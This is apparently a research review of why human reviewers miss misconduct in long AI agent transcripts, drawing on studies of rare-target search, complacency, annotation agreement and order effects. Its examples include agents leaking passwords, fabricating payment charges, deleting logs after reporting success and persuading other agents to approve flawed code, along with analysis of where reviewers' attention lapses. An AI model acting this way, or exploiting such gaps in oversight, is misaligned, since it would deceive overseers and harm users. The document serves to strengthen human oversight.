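People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change.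 Professional searchers, such as radiologists, didn't reliably differ from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

The shift was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirmed that they were right to report nothing, which probably reinforced the habit. Transcript reviewers who get no such feedback may therefore change their criterion less. They might even become stricter and start flagging trivial lapses if they see almost no serious misconduct. In experiments described by Caruso and colleagues, people who sorted items one at a time without feedback began to include more borderline cases in a category as clear examples became rarer.

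People may stop searching sooner when what they are looking for is rare, and a reviewer who reads from the top and stops early will miss misconduct at the end. Rarity alone doesn't make a bad last step easier to miss than a bad first step, because one bad step among 300 is equally rare wherever it appears. Early stopping can't be the only reason people miss rare targets, because they also miss them when they continuously monitor a changing display and have no separate searches to end. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, attribute those misses to a higher threshold for noticing a target.

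One remedy is to plant known targets and tell people afterwards whether they found them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that this reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often they planted the same kind of target. Planting fake password leaks in transcripts might therefore help reviewers notice leaks but not forged test results.

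### Misses after a first find

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality after finding another one in the same image. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Satisfaction of search* by hiding faint faces in photographs of forests. Their 60 untrained participants found 58.3% of the hard-to-see faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of the same faces when the photograph also contained an easy one. Among 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%.

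Stopping early was part of the reason. When the untrained participants missed a hard face, they searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it appeared alone, but only 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy face as well. People who stopped sooner after finding an easy face also tended to have a larger drop in detection.

In *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed that the usual method of calculating this effect exaggerates its size. After correction, two of their own data sets no longer showed a significant effect. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the correction and still found one.

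*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research and gives two other explanations. People may look for more of what they have just found, or the first find may take up attention they need for the second. In one X-ray study, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. So a record showing that step 280 was on a reviewer's screen wouldn't prove that the reviewer took it in.

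After finding one abnormality, radiologists may become less sensitive to a second or require more evidence before reporting it (a higher criterion). In early studies with X-ray film, they mostly found fewer second abnormalities without raising fewer false alarms, which suggests lower sensitivity. In later studies with computed images, detections and false alarms both usually fell, which suggests a higher criterion.

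In an agent transcript, this kind of miss would follow a bad start rather than a good one. A reviewer might find a crash at step 30, write it up as the problem and miss a leaked password at step 280. If the first problem found were a serious violation, the transcript would fail anyway, so the greater danger is a minor early fault that satisfies the reviewer but isn't serious enough to fail the agent.

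### Less checking after success

People who monitor an automated system can become complacent, checking it too rarely and missing failures. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand. A complacent transcript reviewer might stop opening the results of tool calls. They would then flag fewer bad steps and fewer harmless ones, as if their criterion had risen.

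*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes complacency, or excessive trust in a reliable system, from the decline in detection over time. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports an experiment with 16 people in which the researchers expected minds to wander more when automation was more reliable, but found no such link. A reviewer's mind may therefore wander however well the agent is doing.

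The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The silent defects passed the automatic checks, while the visible failures didn't and came with a comment exposing the problem. For example, when the task was to add up members' charges, the code with the silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent before handing in the work. Their instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality.

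Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, or 39%. The other 43 cases ended in different ways:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the required checks | 6 |
| Did general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

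So 39 of the 43 were detection failures in the strict sense. Most participants checked the agent's work, but often in ways that couldn't have revealed the problem.

They were also confident in the faulty work, rating their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for the rest. They also spent longer on tasks in which they found the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

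The order of the tasks may have mattered too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits the idea that one success is enough to make people less careful again. But the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the gap between the two orders remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

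Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue. But between rounds, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three tasks, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. Practice could also have helped.

The study is good evidence that people can confidently accept an agent's faulty work. It can't show that they miss more faults near the end of a long transcript, because it used separate tasks with code to inspect, not early and late parts of one transcript.

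### Skimming and stopping early

The closest test of position comes from code review, in which programmers check changes to software before accepting them. In *First Come First Served* (2022), researchers planted defects in files and varied the order in which reviewers saw the files. The odds of finding a defect were 64% lower when it was in the file shown last. If half of the reviewers would find a defect in an earlier file, about 26% would find it in the last one.

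The effect appeared for a defect involving an unusual case, but not for every kind of defect. One participant habitually looked for missing "break" statements after overlooking them in the past. Such a habit may help people find a familiar error wherever it is. Similarly, a reviewer who always searches a transcript for passwords may find a late leak but miss a less familiar violation next to it.

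*Does Order Matter?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reviewers paid less attention to later parts of a change and reviewed larger changes less effectively. Reviewers can miss more misconduct in a longer transcript even if its position has no effect. A reviewer with an hour per transcript has 36 seconds for each step of a 100-step transcript, but only 12 seconds for each step of a 300-step one. If the reviewer read faster throughout, an early violation would be as easy to miss as a late one.

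Reviewers who stop before the end, in contrast, are more likely to miss late violations than early ones, even if they judge every segment they read perfectly. If a reviewer reads from the top and has a 5% chance of giving up after each segment, the chance of reaching the tenth segment is 63%, and the chance of reaching the twentieth is 38%.

But developers may not read from the top. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they check coding agents. The developers rarely watched the agents work, and most never made a point of reading the agents' reasoning. They skimmed logs and summaries, often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. One said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you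 do?" A developer who works this way could notice a fault in the finished code but miss that the agent had deleted a file halfway through.

Some developers were more careful. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another had noticed that agents start doing things nobody asked for after 30 minutes or an hour, which is a good reason to read the end of a long transcript more closely.

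Dhanorkar and colleagues conducted these interviews in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to get by without watching the agents work. They also wanted working code, while safety reviewers might look more closely at how the agent produced it.

### Why a late miss doesn't prove anchoring

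Anchoring can't directly explain why a reviewer misses a late violation, because a reviewer who hasn't noticed the violation has no reason to adjust their early judgment. A good first impression could still contribute indirectly if it makes the reviewer check less or need more evidence before flagging a step. But reviewers can also miss late misconduct for reasons unrelated to their first impression. Suppose a reviewer spends 50 minutes of a one-hour session on the first half of a transcript, rushes through the rest and misses a password leak at step 290. They would probably have missed it even if the agent had worked badly in the first half.

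| Cause of the miss | More likely near the end? | Does it depend on good early conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or boredom | Yes | No |
| Running out of time or stopping early | Yes, if the reviewer reads from the top | No |
| Reading too fast throughout | No | No |
| Rare violations | Only if the reviewer gives up sooner or learns to expect none | Partly, because clean steps teach the reviewer to expect none |
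| An earlier find | Yes, if there was an earlier problem to find | No |
| Complacency | Yes, after a longer run of successes | Yes |
| A good first impression | Yes, once the reviewer has formed it | Yes |

It would help to tell these causes apart if the experiment varied the agent's early conduct, as suggested earlier for testing attention. The good start and a neutral one would have to take equally long to read. If reviewers then miss the same late violation more often after the good start, the early conduct must have influenced them, but the reason could be complacency rather than anchoring.

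A break before the last part of the transcript could also help show whether reviewers miss late violations because they are tired or because the agent made a good first impression. Mackworth's observers recovered after a rest, so tired reviewers should also catch more violations after one. A short rest gives reviewers no reason to change their opinion of the agent, so if they still miss violations after the break, mainly when the agent started well, fatigue is a less likely explanation.

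## What do human annotations of long agent transcripts show?

Researchers have had people mark errors in more than 2,000 agent transcripts and conversations, mostly to create reference answers for automatic judges. This task is closer to a reviewer's work than judging beads or adjectives. None of these studies placed the same misconduct at different points in a transcript, so the annotations can't establish an order effect, but they show how often two people disagree about what went wrong.

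### Finding the decisive error

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the longest transcripts, taken from 1,140 failed runs on tasks such as repairing software and planning trips. The runs average 156 steps, and the longest has 728. In each run, annotators looked for the root error, the earliest step that introduced a decisive mistake the agents never repaired. The median root error came 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it.

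The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. The researchers compared 310 pairs of annotations in which two students independently examined the same run.

| Distance between the two chosen steps | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% |

In most pairs, the students chose either the same step or steps that were far apart. If they had usually recognised the same mistake but been unsure where it began, more pairs should have chosen nearby steps. Most of these tasks involved several agents with different roles, and in about a third of pairs the students disagreed about which role was responsible. Only 3.8% of those pairs chose the same step, compared with 59.0% of pairs that agreed on the role.

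Someone can understand a mistake and still choose a step far from the reference answer. In one run of 223 steps, the agents planned a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. At step 73, the agent responsible for accommodation began recording nightly prices as totals for two nights, so the flat it later recommended appeared in the plan at $317 instead of $634. A checking agent approved the budget, and a managing agent corrected a different sum but not the price of the flat. With flights at $596, the trip cost $1,230 before food. The reference answer is step 73, but a reader could reasonably choose step 74, where the agent recorded the flat it later recommended. Someone who understood the mistake but chose the final itinerary at step 220 would be 147 steps away from the reference answer.

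Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the students tended to choose steps that were too early or too late. This can't be inferred from the gaps between paired choices, because one of two different choices is always earlier. A researcher would have to compare each student's choice with the final reference answer. Even then, a preference for early steps wouldn't prove primacy, since the instructions asked for the earliest decisive error. A preference for late steps could mean that students overlooked the early error, or that they worked backwards from the failure and stopped too soon.

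The students typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run, compared with about a minute per record for *Risky-Bench*. But the average transcript contains about 182,000 characters, or perhaps 30,000 words. To finish it in that time, they would have had to read 750 to 1,000 words a minute, three or four times faster than most people do. They must have skimmed or skipped a good deal, with help from a language model's factual summaries of the agents' activity. Two students who skipped different parts could easily have chosen different steps.

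Practice may have helped annotators agree. In a trial round on 100 runs, only 24.7% of annotator pairs chose the same step, although those runs may also have been harder. Two experts later settled the disagreements, and the researchers removed 60 of the 1,200 runs they had reviewed because of ambiguity or inadequate annotations. Of the 1,041 runs with usable annotations from the main round, 747 had only one annotator. The researchers checked these runs again, but a second independent annotator might well have chosen a different step.

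On average, the root errors came a quarter of the way through the software repair runs and 60% of the way through the travel planning runs. A reviewer who reads the first half more carefully would therefore be better at finding them in software repair than in travel planning, even if early impressions did not affect their judgment.

### Checking the outcome and listing every error

Annotators in another study agreed much more often. For Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, ten graduate researchers examined 619 failed runs of about 60 steps, in which agents operated a computer's applications. They agreed up to 98.6% of the time, with a Cohen's κ between 0.77 and 0.88. Cohen's κ is agreement corrected for chance. It is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree:

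κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the 98.6% figure goes with a κ in that range, chance agreement must have been at least 88%. Chance agreement is that high only when nearly all the answers are the same, so the highest figure probably comes from a question that usually has the same obvious answer, rather than from choosing one step out of 60.

These annotators also had better ways to check what had happened. They compared each run with a list of pass-or-fail criteria and could inspect screenshots, tool outputs and the saved state of the computer. Hu and colleagues then restored the computer to its starting state, replayed the agent's actions and had annotators confirm that the error appeared, which a reviewer with only a text log can't do.

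In these runs, the median error surfaced 17 steps after it occurred, and 60.0% of errors surfaced only at the final step. In one run, an agent skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up charges instead. The false charges then appeared in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post. A reviewer who accepted step 14 would have little reason to doubt the later documents, which were consistent with each other. Early misconduct can therefore also be hard to catch, even for someone who reads the ending carefully.

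For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark every error rather than only the decisive one. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts, an average of 5.7 per transcript. For each error, they recorded its location, supporting evidence, a description and its severity. The researchers report high agreement between annotators on a separate set of 63 transcripts.

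An annotator who stopped at the first error in every transcript would have missed at least 693 of the 841 errors. Radiologists can miss further abnormalities after finding a first one, and these counts make the same problem a practical concern for transcript reviewers. Many of the errors were small, such as printing a whole output despite a 500-character limit. Deshpande and colleagues had added such limits to some agents' instructions partly to produce errors, so ordinary transcripts may contain fewer errors.

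The number of steps is a poor measure of how much these annotators had to read. The transcripts average only about 13 logged operations, but a single operation can include pages of search results or code, and some transcripts are too long for a language model to process at once. A violation in one of those pages may be easy to miss, even if it occurs in the second operation.

### Departures that begin early or late

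In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) came closest to varying the position of an error. They generated conversations in which an AI assistant followed a set procedure, such as the steps for booking a hotel room. They then regenerated each conversation with an added instruction that made the assistant go wrong. For example, the assistant might tell a user that a viewing was booked without asking which apartment they wanted to see. The assistant began to go wrong at one of four points, from its first turn to about three-quarters of the way through the original conversation. Everything before that point stayed essentially the same.

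Thirty volunteers judged 428 of these conversations, with the correct procedure shown beside each one. They rated how well the assistant followed the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 100, before learning how the researchers had made the conversation. No volunteer saw two versions of the same conversation, because the shared opening would have let them compare the versions directly.

For three of the four kinds of departure, ratings averaged 14 when the departure began at the first turn and 58 when it began at the latest point. Conversations with no departure averaged 94. The researchers excluded the fourth kind from these averages because it added a competing habit, such as confirming every detail, without breaking the procedure.

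A good start therefore went with a better rating, which is consistent with a primacy effect. But an assistant that goes wrong later also has fewer turns in which to behave badly. Across the whole collection, the assistants that went wrong latest did so after an average of 12.5 normal turns and then behaved badly for 8.0. If normal turns are worth 94 and bad ones 14, the plain average would be about 63. The volunteers' average of 58 is slightly lower, as though they gave the good opening 55% of the weight when it made up 61% of the conversation.

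This calculation is rough. The turn counts include all four kinds of departure and many conversations that nobody rated, which could explain a five-point gap. The late turns may also have mattered more because of their content, since a booking assistant that goes wrong near the end may never finish the booking. Still, if volunteers had given the opening much more than its share of the weight, the average should have been well above 63. So there is no sign of strong primacy in conversations of about 20 turns.

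After giving this rating, the volunteers learned what the added instruction was and said whether the assistant had followed it and at which turn it started. They confirmed 91% of the real instructions. The researchers also described instructions that they had never added, and volunteers wrongly confirmed 8% of these in normal conversations. They identified the exact starting turn 67% of the time and came within one turn 77% of the time. This task was easier than finding an unknown problem among hundreds of steps, because the volunteers knew what to look for and the conversations were short.

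The volunteers also learned the true starting point after each conversation. This could have taught them what departures usually look like.

### Concessions after a rejection

People can disagree about short transcripts too. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which one AI agent tries to influence another, for example to get approval for code with a security flaw. They paid 247 online workers to annotate 300 transcripts, none longer than 12 turns. Each transcript took 10 to 40 minutes to annotate.

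Two people annotated 53 of the transcripts and gave the same answer to 68% of the yes-or-no questions about the first agent's behaviour. They would have agreed on about 56% by chance, so κ was only 0.27. Agreement varied greatly from question to question.

| Question about the agent | Same answer | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Did it make a threat? | 77% | 0.39 |
| Did it go beyond neutral facts to persuade? | 58% | 0.17 |
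| Did it offer to change its proposal? | 72% | 0.09 |
| Did it refuse an instruction from its own side? | 66% | 0.08 |

The annotators agreed most about threats, which are often explicit. They had more trouble deciding whether an ordinary argument had become persuasion. Shortening the transcript won't resolve this disagreement, because the annotators interpret the question's wording differently.

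The annotators' answers about changes to the proposal show another way a late event can be left out of a judgment. They were asked whether the agent had offered "at any point" to change its proposal or make new commitments. When an automatic judge answered yes, the annotators agreed only 38% of the time. Smith and colleagues read some of these disagreements and found that the annotators, though working independently, had consistently stopped counting further offers once the second agent had rejected the proposal. The researchers suggest that annotators saw a later concession as separate from the proposal under review.

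The instructions may have contributed to this. They excluded offers made after the agent had accepted the rejection. For instance, an agent that accepts the decision and promises to fix its code in the next version hasn't changed the proposal. But if the agent is still asking for approval and offers to remove the faulty part, the offer should count. An annotator could easily simplify this rule to "nothing counts after the rejection".

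It is also unclear whether the annotators noticed the late offers. If they did but gave them no weight because they considered the matter closed, this resembles a weighting failure. If they missed the offers because they read less carefully once the outcome seemed settled, it was a detection failure. In either case, the rejection could explain the omission even if the annotators had no favourable first impression of the agent.

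Something similar could happen when an agent announces that it has finished. Suppose it reports that all the tests pass and then deletes the logs of its earlier actions. A reviewer judging whether the agent did the task safely may treat the deletion as happening after the task. A form that covers everything up to the last step would remove this ambiguity, though nobody seems to have tested whether it changes ratings.

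### When the reader already knows that something is wrong

Annotators who know that a run failed don't have to decide whether anything is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a student who overlooked the root error still had to choose another step, so the miss appeared as a disagreement. A safety reviewer who overlooks a violation may pass the transcript. The disagreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence of how many violations reviewers would miss.

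| Study | Length of transcript | Did people know beforehand that something was wrong? | Help they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 156 steps on average | Yes, the run had failed | Practice and factual summaries |
| Hu and colleagues | About 60 steps | Yes, the run had failed | Pass-or-fail criteria and records of the computer's state |
| Burdisso and colleagues | About 20 turns | Not when giving the first rating | The correct procedure |
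| Smith and colleagues | At most 12 turns | No | Definitions and examples |

The assistant in Burdisso and colleagues' study departed from the procedure in 342 of the 428 conversations (80%). Volunteers learned this as they worked, so they had good reason to expect departures. Serious violations are probably much rarer in ordinary agent work, which would make them easier to miss.

Annotators who know that an agent failed can also read the transcript in a different order. If an itinerary is over budget, an annotator can start with the final prices and trace them back to the search results. That annotator reads step 220 before step 73, so information late in the transcript may form the first impression. A safety violation often doesn't provide such a starting point, because an agent can leak a password and still deliver a perfect itinerary. None of these studies reports the order in which annotators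 opened or reread the steps.

Most errors in the failed runs were also failures of competence, such as misreading a nightly price. The made-up charges in the payment task were closer to misconduct, but the annotators had to locate that error rather than decide how much it should count against the agent.

Researchers could still use the individual annotations to check whether, among errors that experts eventually confirmed, the original annotators missed late ones more often than early ones of the same type. This would be a simple first look at position, although it would need many runs with at least two annotators. It couldn't isolate an order effect, because a late error leaves less time for its consequences to appear, and readers may notice an error because of its consequences.

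## Does one transcript change the rating of the next?

A reviewer who has just read a disastrous transcript may rate the next one differently because of it. Researchers have found this kind of carry-over in judgments of tweets, translations, research proposals and asylum claims, though the next judgment sometimes shifts toward the previous one and sometimes away from it. Nobody seems to have measured it with agent transcripts.

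Carry-over can take several forms. Assimilation moves a rating toward the previous one, perhaps because the reviewer anchors on the last score, while contrast moves it away. Drift is a gradual change in the reviewer's standard over many transcripts. A reviewer may also feel that a fail is due after a run of passes. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random streak makes the opposite outcome more likely.

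Whether people assimilate or contrast two items may depend on whether they see them as belonging together. In 1992, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless reported that reminding people of scandal-ridden politicians lowered their trust in politicians in general, but raised their trust in other politicians they rated individually. Similarly, a bad transcript might lower a reviewer's rating of the next one if both come from the same agent, but raise it if they come from different agents. Some carry-over is reasonable for the same agent, because if it leaked a password in one task, the reviewer has grounds to doubt an innocent explanation in the next.

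### Ratings of short texts

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether online crowd workers' rating of one item affects their rating of the next. They predicted each rating from the worker's previous rating and a reference answer for the current item. If workers judge each item on its own, the previous rating should not improve the prediction.

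In two tasks with two possible answers, workers tended to give the opposite of their previous answer. One task asked which of two events happened first. If a reasonably accurate worker had a 50% chance of giving an answer after the opposite one, they would have only about a 36% chance of giving it after the same one. In the other task, which asked whether one text followed from another, the chance would fall from 50% to 46%. Contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain both results.

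Workers who scored translations on a 100-point slider showed assimilation instead. If a reliable worker's previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next score was 0.03 standard deviations higher. The increase was 0.19 for workers whose ratings the researchers rejected as poor. Among the reliable workers, the effect shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-translation batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they needed time to get used to the scale.

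In a simpler comparison, translations that followed a high-scoring one got scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Everyone rated a batch in the same order, so averaging 15 people's scores only reduced the gap to 0.12. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in quality, because the comparison doesn't correct for quality and good translations may have followed other good ones by chance. The estimate of 0.03 does correct for quality, but it may be too low because Mathur and colleagues measured quality by the workers' average score, which the previous translation could already have affected.

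Good workers who rated the emotions in news headlines showed no reliable carry-over from one headline to the next, possibly because they gave six other ratings between two ratings of the same emotion. Carry-over may also be weaker between long transcripts, since half an hour of reading can separate two ratings.

One annotator's account suggests a contrast effect. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts had four people rate 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), each person in a different random order. Two of them rated 250 of the texts again four months later. One said afterwards that a run of subjective texts might have made them look for signs of objectivity and rate the next texts as more objective. The researchers suggest that the different orders may partly explain why annotators disagreed, but they didn't test this. The two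 annotators agreed much more the second time, but the researchers had chosen 220 of the 250 texts because of extreme disagreement, so some improvement was likely anyway.

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels from 908 people in the US, each of whom judged a batch of up to 50 tweets. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to get a hate speech label, and 4.5 points less likely to get an offensive language label. The researchers think fatigue or boredom may be the main cause. If transcript reviewers also became less likely to flag problems as they worked, agents near the end of the queue would look safer.

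The main objection is that everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order. There were only 60 batches, so the later tweets may have been milder by chance, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomisation could have produced the decline. Their margins of error also seem to treat the roughly 15 labels for each tweet as independent. If two people's labels for the same tweet had a correlation of 0.4, the margins would be about 2.6 times as wide, and the decline in hate speech labels would no longer be statistically significant.

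### After a run of similar verdicts

People expect random sequences to alternate more often than they do. A fair coin tossed 20 times has a 46% chance of landing the same way at least five times in a row, but many people would find such a streak suspicious. If one transcript in ten contains a violation and the queue is in random order, then even after ten clean transcripts, the next one still has a 10% chance of containing a violation. A reviewer who thinks a violation is overdue may need less evidence to fail the next transcript.

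In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were less likely to make the same decision twice in a row. The bias was slight, according to a summary of the research republished by the broadcaster PBS. It was stronger after longer streaks of the same decision, among less experienced people, when successive cases were similar or close together in time, and when people had less incentive to be accurate. An inexperienced reviewer who gets a flat fee for each of fifty runs of the same task may therefore be especially prone to it.

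The main objection to the gambler's fallacy explanation is that contrast could produce the same pattern, and Chen and colleagues say they can't completely rule it out. They consider quotas, learning and a wish to treat everyone fairly less consistent with the evidence. A researcher could test for contrast in transcript ratings by comparing the verdicts that follow a narrow pass with those that follow a flawless one. If contrast is the cause, the flawless pass should have more effect, because contrast depends on how good the previous transcript was. Both passes should have the same effect if the cause is the gambler's fallacy, which depends only on the previous verdict.

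### Stricter standards as violations become rare

In one of seven studies in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments, as if they sat on an ethics board. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. For some of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while students for whom the share stayed constant did not.

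Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the in-between dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. If reviewers behave like this, they may start to fail transcripts they would once have passed, which would make an agent's safety record seem to improve less than it has.

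This seems to conflict with the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback can explain the difference. The researchers reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and analysed data from 51 people. People called more dots blue when they got no feedback, but fewer when they were told after each dot whether they were right. The dots were in plain view, whereas transcript reviewers have to find a hidden password leak before they can judge it, so they could still miss one even if they become stricter about borderline acts.

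The shift in standards may itself result from many small carry-over effects. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model by Robert Wilson in which people judge each item in contrast to earlier items but also tend to repeat their earlier answers. Contrast increases the shift, and repetition reduces it. When Devine and colleagues repeated the dots and ethics tasks with 60 younger and 60 older adults, the older group's standards shifted less, partly because they repeated their answers more. The two tendencies may also help explain why researchers find contrast in some tasks and assimilation in others.

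Attempts to repeat this research have had mixed results. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, Lukas Roeseler reported reproducing the first dots result from the original data, but a student Roeseler supervised failed to replicate the study with new online participants. The comment gives no sample size, and Lyu and colleagues did find the effect online.

In 2024, Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, failed to replicate a related study led by Sean Devine. In the original, as thin bodies became more common, young women became more likely to judge ambiguous bodies as overweight. The replication, with 201 participants, found a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect in the same direction. But both studies showed participants few bodies in the range where judgments were most likely to change, so the failure is only weak evidence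 against the effect.

The effect may also depend on what is being judged. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that it seems to occur for judgments of women's bodies but not men's. They also describe research in which adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or removed the effect. Including an occasional flagrant violation in the queue might therefore help keep reviewers' standards steady, though this is untested for transcripts.

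### A borderline transcript in two queues

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of old drafts that the user hadn't mentioned. A reviewer with no carry-over would give the transcript 5 out of 9, which is exactly the pass mark. One reviewer reads it straight after a flagrant violation that scored 1. Another reads it after five clean runs that each scored 9. If s is the score the transcript deserves and p is the previous score, a simple formula for the rating is

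rating = s + k(p − s)

Here k is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. The table uses 0.1 and −0.1.

| Mechanism | After a flagrant violation | After five clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Contrast | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Expecting the run to end | Slightly above 5, if anything | Below 5 |
| Stricter standard as violations become rare | About 5 | Below 5 |
| Drift from fatigue | Depends on the place in the queue | Depends on the place in the queue |

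The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. With the 0.03 that Mathur and colleagues found for reliable workers, assimilation would give 4.88 after the violation and 5.12 after the clean runs, a tiny difference on the scale but enough to change a fail into a pass.

Research on simple stimuli gives some support to the contrast row. Stewart, Brown and Chater found that people classified a borderline item more accurately after a very different one from the opposite category than after a very different one from the same category. So if deleting the drafts was a violation, reviewers might recognise it more often after a clean run than after the password leak.

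Three of the mechanisms predict a rating below 5 after five clean runs, so a low rating can't show which one was responsible. Having other reviewers read the same transcript after only one clean run would help. If reviewers are only contrasting the transcript with the one just before it, the rating should again be 4.6. If they expect the streak of clean runs to end, or have become stricter because violations are rare, the rating should be lower after five clean runs than after one.

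### Mistaking carry-over for an effect within transcripts

Carry-over can make reviewers seem to excuse late misconduct even when they weigh every step fairly. Suppose a lab compares ten transcripts with an early violation to ten with an equally serious late one, and all twenty deserve a 3. The lab has sorted its queue of 100 transcripts from shortest to longest. A violation at step 280 can only occur in a long transcript, so the late violations tend to be near the end of the queue. Their average position is 75th, compared with 25th for the early ones.

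If fatigue raises ratings by 0.01 with each transcript, the transcripts with early violations average 3.25 and those with late violations average 3.75. The half-point gap comes entirely from the transcripts' places in the queue, though it looks like a primacy effect within transcripts.

Clusters of violations can have a similar effect. Suppose a faulty version of an agent always goes wrong near the end of its task, and the lab leaves all of that version's transcripts together in the queue. With the contrast formula above, a violation that deserves a 3 gets a 2.4 after a clean transcript but a 3 after an equally bad one. Most of the late violations follow other violations, so they look less serious than early violations scattered among clean runs. Assimilation would have the opposite effect, which would look like recency, because the same violation would get a 3.6 after a clean transcript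 and a 3 after another violation.

Adding more reviewers won't solve this if they all read the same queue, so the lab should shuffle it separately for each of them.

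## Does rating a transcript in segments remove the bias?

Scoring segments separately can stop an agent's early conduct from influencing how people judge its later misconduct, but only if a different person scores each segment. It can also hide misconduct that is visible only across several segments. Nobody seems to have tested the method with human reviewers of agent transcripts, so most of the evidence comes from exams, translations, summaries and ratings of lecturers.

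### Cutting, showing context and scoring

A lab using this method splits the transcript into segments, decides how much of the rest to show with each one, has people score the segments, and combines the scores using a rule fixed in advance. Because the rule is fixed, a reviewer who notices a password leak in the last segment can't give that segment less weight just for coming last.

Segment boundaries should fall between complete steps of the agent's work. If a boundary separates a tool call from its result, neither reviewer sees the whole step. A segment can also contain too much information for one judgment. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for checking long summaries against their sources, splits sentences into clauses for this reason.

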